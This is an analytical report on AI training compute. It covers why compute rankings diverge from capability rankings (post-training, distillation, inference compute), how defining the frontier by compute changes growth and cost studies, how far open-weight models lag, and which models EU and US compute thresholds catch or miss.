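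### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scores 137.7, although Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that GPT-5 was trained with about a sixth as much compute (6.6 × 10^25 FLOP against 3.8 × 10^26). Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

Epoch AI's lower estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, from mid-2025, would make the two runs almost equal. But Epoch based that estimate on benchmark scores, so it is probably too low for a model that performs poorly for its compute.

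By the formula from Ho and colleagues, matching GPT-5's lead of 0.56 units on their scale with unchanged methods would take about 28 times as much compute (e^(0.56 / 0.168)). GPT-5 also used 5.8 times less compute than the model it outranked, so it was very roughly 160 times as compute-efficient. The range of Llama slopes gives estimates from about 95 to 600 times. Ordinary progress at 6x a year would improve efficiency by a factor of only about 2.2 in the five months between the releases.

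Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the lower compute mainly to new post-training techniques. Until reasoning models appeared in September 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustrative example, OpenAI could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training spending at $2 million, and get the same overall performance. The tenfold estimate rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

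Even a tenfold saving combined with five months of ordinary progress comes to about 22x, well short of 160x. Either GPT-4.5's training run was unusually inefficient or post-training had improved a great deal since the first reasoning models, but the estimates are too rough to determine which.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt huge numbers of problems, and each attempt takes more compute with a larger model. Developers also need many experiments to find out what works, and time to design and collect suitable problems. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI may also have wanted a smaller model because it is cheaper to run, though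 Epoch AI gives this less weight, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

A shortage of chips also made a larger run unattractive. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Continuing the old pattern would have required a training run of 10^27 FLOP, which could have occupied around half of those GPUs for three months. OpenAI needed them to serve its users and run experiments.

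The comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The two models might therefore rank in the same order by total development compute as they do by capability.

### Did GPT-6 use more compute?

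In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. Epoch reasoned that post-training compute was growing too fast to stay small for long, and that OpenAI would then return to larger runs in its new data centers. Possible obstacles were shortages of good pre-training text and of problems for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and by November 2026 Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Without a public compute figure for these models, outsiders can't check the forecast directly. In July 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

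The indirect evidence favors the forecast. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates the monthly capacity of a single site. Twenty GPT-4-scale runs take about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so by December 2025 one data center could do as much computation in a month as GPT-4.5's entire training run. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5, and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5, took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That would be more than three times the compute of GPT-4.5 and earlier than You's forecast of no new run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. No official figures support the guess, so it is weak evidence.

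### Computation while answering

A developer can also raise a model's score after training by letting it write out more steps before it answers. Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort setting from low to maximum adds 14 points to its score on the Artificial Analysis index without any extra training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 41 with reasoning off and 50 with it on, according to MIRI's analysis.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked behind Grok 3 with reasoning off, but level with it or ahead with reasoning on. Grok 3 scored between 45 and 50 on the same index and had used about ten times as much training compute.

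A rough calculation shows how little computation this takes compared with training. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 40 billion active parameters that writes 20,000 tokens per answer uses

2 × 40 billion × 20,000 = 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP

for each question. A test of 200 questions takes 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of a training run of 10^24 FLOP. The cost becomes large only when many people use the model, since a billion such answers would take 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

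A developer can spend less on training and leave users to pay more for each answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B with a tenth of the training compute, but its answers cost more because it wrote many more tokens at a similar price per token. Someone paying for millions of answers may therefore rank the two models differently from someone comparing only their capabilities.

Tools can also make a model more capable without additional training. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which scores much higher with tools than without them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, makes a Claude model more capable by connecting it to other software.

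### Compute spent on another model

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns more from each example than it would in ordinary pre-training, because it trains on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only the token that came next. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. Developers can also train the student on new text written by the teacher, called synthetic data.

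For a distilled model, Epoch AI normally counts only the compute used in the student's own pre-training and post-training. Under this rule, DistilBERT used about 33 times less compute than BERT, its teacher. If BERT's training is also counted, DistilBERT's total is 103 percent of BERT's, so it ranks above BERT by compute.

An invented example shows how much the choice of which compute to count can matter. A student model is trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a rival without a teacher is trained with 10^25. Training the student's teacher took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and using the teacher to write data for the student took another 5 × 10^23, a quarter of the student's own training compute. Epoch AI gives about the same share for Microsoft's phi-4, which learned from text written by GPT-4o, but calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

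| What counts | Student's total (FLOP) | Rank against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student's training | 2.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| Also the teacher's work on the data | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below |
| Also half the teacher's training, shared by two students | 3.3 × 10^25 | Above |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 6.3 × 10^25 | Above |

Each rule for counting a distilled model's compute has a drawback. Counting only the student's training makes the student look very efficient. Adding the teacher's full compute to every student's total counts the same operations several times. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would lower an existing model's total whenever the developer trained another student. Any rule that includes the teacher also can't be applied if the teacher belongs to a company that doesn't publish its compute.

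Counting the compute used to train a model's teacher can also change whether the model is flagged as frontier. Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from Llama 4 Behemoth. According to Epoch AI, Behemoth used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4, or over 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither of the smaller models was among the eleven largest in the mid-2025 list, but both would have passed the top-five cutoff of 5 × 10^25 FLOP if Behemoth's training had been included.

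Epoch AI's current rule also treats two kinds of model differently, even though both depend on an earlier training run. It counts Llama 3.1-405B's training compute toward a model that starts from Llama's parameters, but not toward a model trained on Llama's output.

Distillation explains how developers can catch up using less compute, but it does less to explain how they get ahead. As Epoch AI notes, a developer that has never trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to reach its existing level with less compute, but not to go beyond that level with another 10^25 FLOP. A small model can still surpass its teacher if it also gets reasoning training. According to Epoch AI's post, there is some chance that o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5. If so, some of the benefit of GPT-4.5's larger training run went into a model with a lower compute count.

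The count also excludes other kinds of compute. Reinforcement learning often relies on a reward model, a separate model that scores the answers. Training one can require millions of sample responses, and Epoch AI doesn't include this work in the main model's total. Developers also use models to filter training text and create practice problems.

### Large runs that disappoint

Epoch AI writes that Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly outperform competing developers' best models on benchmarks, despite the compute used to train it. Most leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. At fivefold growth per year, the rate for the largest training runs, the compute frontier would have risen about 56-fold over the same period.

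A threefold advantage in compute can disappear quickly. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, it adds 0.168 × ln(3), or about 0.18 units, while the frontier was gaining 0.55 units a year. A developer with three times its rivals' compute and equally good methods would be about four months ahead, and would lose that lead if its larger model took four months longer to train and release.

Large runs are also harder to get right. Developers can compare many recipes on small models, but they can't afford to repeat the largest run if it goes badly. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Some developers may use compute to make up for weaker methods. In Transformer, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says xAI "tried to brute force their way to a result"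 with Grok 4.

A compute flag depends on how much compute the developer used, so it includes large training runs that went poorly. A capability ranking leaves those out and selects the runs that went unusually well. The two lists would therefore differ even if every compute estimate were exact. A flag also includes models trained with large amounts of compute for other purposes, such as the later versions of AlphaGo or Google's Veo video generators.

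### When post-training catches up

Reasoning training makes compute rankings differ most from capability rankings while it is still a small part of total compute. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reasoning training takes 1. Tripling reasoning training raises the total only from 101 to 103, so a large gain in capability hardly changes the model's compute rank. If both take 100 units, tripling reasoning training doubles the total from 200 to 400, and the better model also moves up the compute ranking.

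At the tenfold growth every four months that Epoch AI cites, post-training compute would rise from 1 percent of pre-training compute to match it in eight months. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that such growth could hardly last much more than another year. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research similarly expected that progress might slow once reinforcement learning used as much compute as developers had available. Cases like GPT-5 outranking GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute should then become rarer, although the compute count would still exclude reward models and other supporting work.

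The other causes don't depend on post-training using little compute. Users can still get higher scores by letting models write longer answers, and more reinforcement learning may increase that benefit. Distillation becomes more useful as the best teacher models improve. Developers will also keep using different methods and data, and the differences in data may matter more than those in algorithms. Epoch AI observes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a likelier explanation than algorithms that help only at larger scale.

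## What changes in a study when the frontier is defined by compute?

A study can find that the training compute of frontier models grows about 5x a year if it tracks the largest training runs, or only about 1.6x a year if it tracks the most capable models. Epoch AI noted the discrepancy in September 2025. At 5x a year, the largest run would have grown about 56-fold in the two and a half years after GPT-4, but most state-of-the-art models in that period, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A threefold rise over that period is about 1.55x a year (3^(1/2.5)).

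The 56-fold figure comes from a trend line, and the compute used in the largest known training run grew by less. The table compares GPT-4 (March 2023, an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) with the leader under each definition in mid-2025.

| Definition of the frontier | Leader | Compute relative to GPT-4 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 24x | 3.9x |
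| Highest ECI score | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.1x | 1.6x |

Both 2025 estimates are "Speculative", so the error model used earlier for misflagging gives only about a 75 percent chance that Grok 4 used more compute than GPT-5.

The definition of the frontier matters most when someone extrapolates. A forecaster who assumed that compute would grow 4x a year from GPT-4's level would have predicted a training run of 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025, very close to the estimate for Grok 4. The same method would have predicted 5.9 × 10^26 FLOP for the best model of August 2025, about nine times the estimate for GPT-5.

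### How the selection rule changes the result

A top-N rule admits a model only if its compute is high, so a study of compute growth that uses the rule selects models by the variable it measures. Because earlier models stay in the ranking, the cutoff can rise but never fall. Suppose N is 1, so that only record-setting runs count, and the largest runs of four successive years use 100, 300, 200 and 150 units of compute. The rule keeps only the first two, which show growth of 3x a year, whereas a line fitted to the logarithms of all four shows 1.08x.

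Records also rise just because developers train more models. Suppose that training compute follows the same normal distribution every year on a log10 scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The largest of 10 models will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of 100 about 2.51. Going from 10 models a year to 100 raises the record about ninefold, even though the typical training run is no larger.

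A compute rule also drops leading models that used little compute, which distorts any study of how much compute a given capability requires. A researcher who looked only at the two largest runs of early 2025, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, would conclude that an ECI score of about 139 required 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, although DeepSeek-R1 reached it with about a hundredth of that. Dropping these models can only make the estimate too high, because removing models from a sample never lowers the least compute used to reach a given score.

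Missing compute values can also make the frontier appear to fall when it has risen. In Epoch AI's table of May 2026, GPT-5 has the highest ECI score of any 2025 model with a compute estimate, at 150.0. The best 2026 model with both values is Kimi K2.5, at 148.2, so a chart limited to such models would show the frontier falling by 1.8 points. It actually rose by 9.4 points from GPT-5's score, to the 159.4 of GPT-5.5 Pro, which has no compute estimate.

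Gaps in compute data can change how fast the field appears to grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable models from 2023 that came from a new training run, of which 44 have a compute estimate. The full count has grown 12 percent a year since 2010, while the count with estimates has grown 18 percent. If both rates continued, models with estimates would outnumber all models by about 2032, which is impossible, so part of the 18 percent must come from estimates covering a larger share of models.

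Changing N has little effect on growth rates because the cutoffs tend to rise together. In Epoch AI's 2024 data, the growth rate stays between 5.15x and 5.44x a year for every N from 5 to 20. If the top-five and top-ten cutoffs both rise fivefold from their mid-2025 levels of 5.0 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, either rule shows growth of 5x. The two rules would give different growth rates only if the ratio between the cutoffs changed. For example, if many developers trained models with nearly the same amount of compute and both cutoffs reached 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the top-five cutoff would have grown 5x and the top-ten cutoff 7.4x.

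The choice of N matters more for questions about who is at the frontier. The top five models on the mid-2025 list all come from American companies, while the top ten includes one Chinese model, GLM-4-Plus. A study of whether China had a frontier model by compute would therefore find none with a top-five cutoff and one with a top-ten cutoff. The second result would depend on a compute estimate for GLM-4-Plus that Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores.

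### Spending, chips and energy

For questions about spending, chips or electricity, the models with the most training compute are the right ones to study, because a disappointing run uses as many chips and as much power as a successful run of the same size.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute grows 4x to 5x a year, and several ways of selecting models give similar rates. Compute for all notable models grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024. For models that were in the top ten by training compute when released, it grew 5.3x a year over the whole period and 4.2x a year after about 2018. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown to early deep learning experiments being small compared with the available hardware, which left room for fast growth. In this account, growth became harder beyond about 10^22 FLOP because developers needed large dedicated clusters.

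The estimate of recent growth, 4.2x a year, excludes the two later versions of AlphaGo, which a general capability ranking would also exclude. Including them lowers the preferred model's estimate to 3.3x a year because they raise the starting level.

Epoch AI also recommends the 4x to 5x rate as a baseline for future growth, and says compute is worth tracking partly because it helps predict AI capabilities. The rate is less reliable as a guide to capabilities, because since GPT-4 the training compute of the most capable models has grown more slowly than that of the largest runs. Defining the frontier by capability would therefore give a much lower growth rate for 2023 to 2025. The difference was probably small before then, since compute and capability ranked models in nearly the same order in early 2023.

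Epoch AI also broke down the growth of the largest runs into its causes. It fitted a separate trend to each part of the calculation, using models that were in the top ten at release, mostly from 2018 onwards.

| Component | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed of the hardware | 1.41x |
| Number of chips | 1.69x |
| Length of the training run | 1.53x |

More chips account for about 40 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly, because the data are missing different values for different models. Among models with all three values, the product grows 4.3x a year. When only the top five models are counted, the share due to more chips rises to 48 percent, though the difference is not statistically significant.

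Faster hardware (1.41x a year) and more chips (1.69x a year) together give growth of 2.4x a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports the same 2.4x for the computing power behind frontier training runs, using the top five language models at release. The rest of the growth in compute came from longer runs, which cannot lengthen forever. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth would fall to about 2.4x a year unless developers added chips faster or spread training across more data centers. The total computing power of Nvidia chips worldwide grows about 2.3x a year, so much faster growth in training compute would require a rising share of that total.

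Defining the frontier by capability would make these limits look more distant, because the best model doesn't always need the largest cluster. But the study would then no longer address when the largest runs will reach them.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) started with 276 models that had a compute estimate and were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, and kept the 45 that were in the top ten by compute at release. It estimated the cost of each final training run as the hardware value the run used up plus electricity. That cost rose 2.4x a year from 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. GPT-4 cost about $40 million on this measure, and if costs kept growing at 2.4x a year, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

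Cottier and colleagues checked whether their result depended on how they selected models. Taking the top 3, 5 or 20 models gave similar cost growth, as did most other rules. The exception was a rule that kept the models furthest above the long-run compute trend. It left out many early models and produced a flatter cost trend.

The same trend would put the cost of the largest run of July 2025 at about $300 million. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million. That is reasonably close, since single estimates in the cost study are accurate only to within a factor of three to five. The two figures may also not include exactly the same costs.

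The result is very different for the most capable model. If OpenAI paid as much per operation as xAI, GPT-5's final training run cost about $66 million. That is 1.7 times the cost for GPT-4 almost two and a half years earlier, whereas the cost of the largest run grew more than twelvefold. Both compute estimates have large errors, so the $66 million figure does too, but cost growth is clearly slower for the most capable model unless those estimates are badly wrong.

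The choice of definition affects Cottier and colleagues' warning that only the best-funded organizations will be able to pay for frontier training runs. That follows for the largest runs, but it is less clear for the most capable models. On the other hand, the final run is only part of what a developer pays for. They estimate that all the compute used during development comes to 1.2 to 4 times the final run, and that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total cost of the four models they studied in detail. A developer that uses better methods to save on its final run may need more experiments and more researchers, so defining the frontier by capability would lower the growth in final-run costs by more than the growth in total costs.

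The compute definition doesn't have this weakness when a study is about electricity, because a grid operator has to supply the power for a training run whether or not the resulting model is any good. Cottier and colleagues find that the power capacity needed for frontier training runs doubled every year. Gemini Ultra needed the most, about 35 megawatts, and the trend would reach 1 gigawatt by 2029.

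### Counting the models near the frontier

Forecasts of how many models a rule based on a compute threshold would cover also need to define the frontier by compute. Epoch AI first projects the size of the largest training run each year from investment, hardware prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that other models are spread below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010, samples the expected number of models from that distribution, and counts those above the threshold.

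Its median forecast is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, gives 61 by 2030, and an aggressive one gives 528. Each training run counts once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model. The count also covers only notable models, which matters more for lower thresholds. In May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable.

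Another forecast puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Its count of models within a factor of ten of the largest run is much steadier, at a median of 14 to 16 a year, because that cutoff rises with the largest run.

Neither kind of count shows how many models will reach a particular capability. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in two years. Many more developers can afford the smaller run, so the number of models above a fixed capability would grow faster than the number above a fixed amount of compute.

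The relative count changes too. Within the Llama 3.1 family, a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to about nine ECI points, so "within nine points of the leader" is a rough capability version of "within a factor of ten of the largest run". In the May 2026 table, at least 16 models released in the preceding six months were within nine points of GPT-5.5 Pro, or 13 if each "Pro" version is counted together with its standard version. Epoch AI's median scenario implies only about seven notable models within a factor of ten of the largest run for all of 2026. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because several of the 13 may share a pre-training run. None of the 16 has a compute estimate, so nobody can check how many are also within a factor of ten of the largest run.

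### How far behind are open-weight models?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, used an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the estimate for GPT-4, so it still trailed a model more than three years older in compute. But it roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index only 2.2 months after that model's release, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*.

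The two measures used to give closer results. Epoch AI's 2024 report on open and closed models compared them on both benchmark results and training compute, according to Time. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B passed the original GPT-4 on both compute and the ECI, so open-weight models took at most 16 months to catch up with GPT-4 on either measure.

Epoch AI's newer estimates use only capability. In October 2025, it found that open-weight models had lagged the best models by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and an average gap of 8 ECI points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. For each day, Epoch AI takes the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, meaning that the open-weight model outscores it in at least 5 percent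 of resampled versions of the index.

That is a generous test. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and came out on 20 April 2026, five months after the first model to beat that score, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November 2025). If the resampling also treated Kimi K2.6 as plausibly level with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the lag would be measured from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026 and would shrink to two and a half months. Across the whole period, Epoch AI's average lag rises from four months to six if the open-weight model needs the higher score.

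The same day-by-day method works with compute instead of the ECI. Llama 3.1-405B is still the largest open-weight training run with a compute estimate, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had already exceeded it in December 2023, with an estimated 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. This gives an average lag of about 27 months over January to May 2026. The Gemini estimate is uncertain, however. If the true figure is below Llama 3.1-405B's, the next clearly larger runs are Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the lag would be about 13 months.

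The relevant lag depends on why someone is asking. The 2024 report described the lag as a window in which policymakers and AI companies can assess new capabilities before open models have them. A policymaker who used the compute lag would expect that window to last one to two years, but Epoch AI estimates that it lasts four to six months. The compute lag is informative about whether developers of open-weight models are able and willing to pay for training runs as large as those of their closed rivals.

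Other estimates of the capability lag range from about two months to ten.

| Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, recent record-setting open models | 2 to 3.5 |
| ECI, January to May 2026, plausible tie | 4 |
| ECI, January to May 2026, higher score required | 6 |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The estimates for public and private benchmarks come from *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that uses about 110 results. Developers cannot train on private questions, so the longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that open-weight models' public scores come partly from preparation for known tests. The Artificial Analysis figures are lower partly because they measure the lag on the day a new open model sets a record. Epoch AI's average also includes the weeks afterwards, when closed models move ahead and no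 new open model has arrived.

Estimates based on single releases can also change quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap, almost ten months, at the release of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The LessWrong post puts the narrowest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 one month later. The two sources use different tests, but a real change within a month is plausible because R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with reasoning training added.

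Epoch AI thinks its four-month estimate may be too low. It cites the weaker results on private benchmarks and the fact that closed developers do not always release their most capable models. The evidence from private benchmarks would fit a true capability lag of eight to ten months, which would still be shorter than either estimate of the compute lag.

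## What do compute thresholds in law catch and miss?

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 FLOP, to define frontier models. According to published estimates, the European threshold catches GPT-4 but misses several models from late 2025 that score far higher. The American threshold probably misses GPT-5, which was the highest-scoring model when it came out.

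### How the European threshold works

The systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower compute threshold for that category, more than 10^23 FLOP, and also requires the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, according to the Commission guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The ability requirement excludes specialized systems like AlphaGo, which a flag based only on compute includes.

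The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a general-purpose model can get systemic-risk status. The model can have "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the systemic-risk category covers the most advanced models at any given time, plus others with an equivalent impact. The law therefore uses a fixed amount of compute as evidence that a model has reached a moving capability frontier.

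Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. A developer can learn this before training starts, because developers allocate chips to large runs in advance. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), this argument must be based on the model's capabilities. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the model keeps its systemic-risk status if the arguments are too weak.

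The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also lists benchmark results and reach, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

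The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, have a model withdrawn, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The amended text keeps the 10^25 threshold, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) reports no later change to these rules.

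### Which models fall on each side

The table applies both thresholds to ten models. The compute estimate for DeepSeek-R1 comes from MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The other compute estimates and all the ECI scores come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
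| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.1 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 139.9 | No | No |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.2 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 | No | No |
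| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No | No |

The 10^26 threshold catches GPT-4.5 and misses GPT-5, which scores 12 points higher. GPT-5's compute estimate is labeled "Speculative", so the error model used earlier gives about a 40 percent chance that its true compute was above 10^26.

The 10^25 threshold catches GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B but misses four models that outscore them by at least 10 points. Kimi K2.5 has about a 35 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. Whether Kimi K2.5 counts as a miss depends on the law's purpose. It was 5.5 points behind GPT-5.2 at its release, so it was arguably not among the most advanced models of its time, but it was more capable than any model that existed when the EU adopted the threshold in 2024.

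In March 2023, GPT-4 was the most capable model in the world and a regulator would have wanted to examine it, so flagging it is a false alarm only in hindsight.

These estimates also count computation differently from the law. The AI Act's Recital 111, which Heim and Koessler quote, includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. Epoch AI normally leaves out the computation another model used to generate training data. The difference could matter for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Epoch AI puts at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, because 4 percent more would take it over the threshold. Kimi K2.5 would need 72 percent more.

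Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to the total, and that developers fine-tune the same model too often to keep measuring it. The 1 percent estimate is now out of date. DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, and post-training has grown quickly across the industry.

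Compute thresholds can also miss significant changes that a company makes to someone else's model. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes a significant change when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Reasoning training can use well under a third of the original compute and still transform a model, as it did for R1-Zero and probably for OpenAI's o1. The compute test would miss such modifications, although the general wording about capabilities might still cover them.

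No public compute estimates exist for the leading models of 2026, so outside researchers cannot compare them with either threshold. The Commission can require developers to supply the figures.

### A filter before the tests

Supporters of compute thresholds want to use them to select which models get tested. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, describe a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". They accept that compute doesn't track every risk or precisely measure how harmful a model may be. But it corresponds roughly to performance, developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues also see uses for compute where no threshold exists. For example, a court could treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm.

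Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should give regulators a view of potentially dangerous models and make companies invest in understanding the risks. Evaluations should then determine which safeguards a model needs. Regulators could require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers can drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary.

A large training run is also hard to hide. Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without revealing how the model works. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take them 20 years, so crossing it in a few months requires well over a thousand chips. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in autumn 2024, doubts that any company would spend hundreds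 of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it.

Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would avoid the need for a proxy, but Transformer argues that it would require thousands of expensive evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and that many startups couldn't afford it. Simple filters other than compute, such as the number of users, can't be measured until after release.

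### Is the link to risk too weak?

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes the case to policymakers. Doctors can use a threshold for low birth weight because good evidence links weight to harm. Cohere argues that the link between compute and harm is much weaker, because capability also depends on data, architecture and fine-tuning, and risk also depends on where people use a model and how much safety work went into it.

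Most of Cohere's examples are small models that outperform much larger ones, as Llama-3 8B does Falcon 180B. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare parameter counts, and training a small model on a lot of text can use a lot of compute. The 2025 models in the table support Cohere's point better. Cohere also objected that probably no existing model met the thresholds, but the table shows that this is no longer true for 10^25.

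Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper misjudges what thresholds are for. They see a threshold as a first filter, which can be crude if better tests follow. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because testing can clear them. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach the tests.

Transformer argues that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in them first. It suggested a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected for GPT-5. But GPT-5 turned out to use only about three times as much compute as GPT-4. A regulator who followed this advice in 2024 could easily have set the threshold at 10^26 operations and missed GPT-5.

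The argument is stronger for a threshold of 10^25. None of the four models below it in the table led the field at release, and GPT-5 had passed Kimi K2.5's score more than five months before Kimi K2.5 reached it. A regulator watching only models above 10^25 would have seen that level of capability first in a covered model. That helps if the aim is early warning, but it helps less once a capability is available in an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify.

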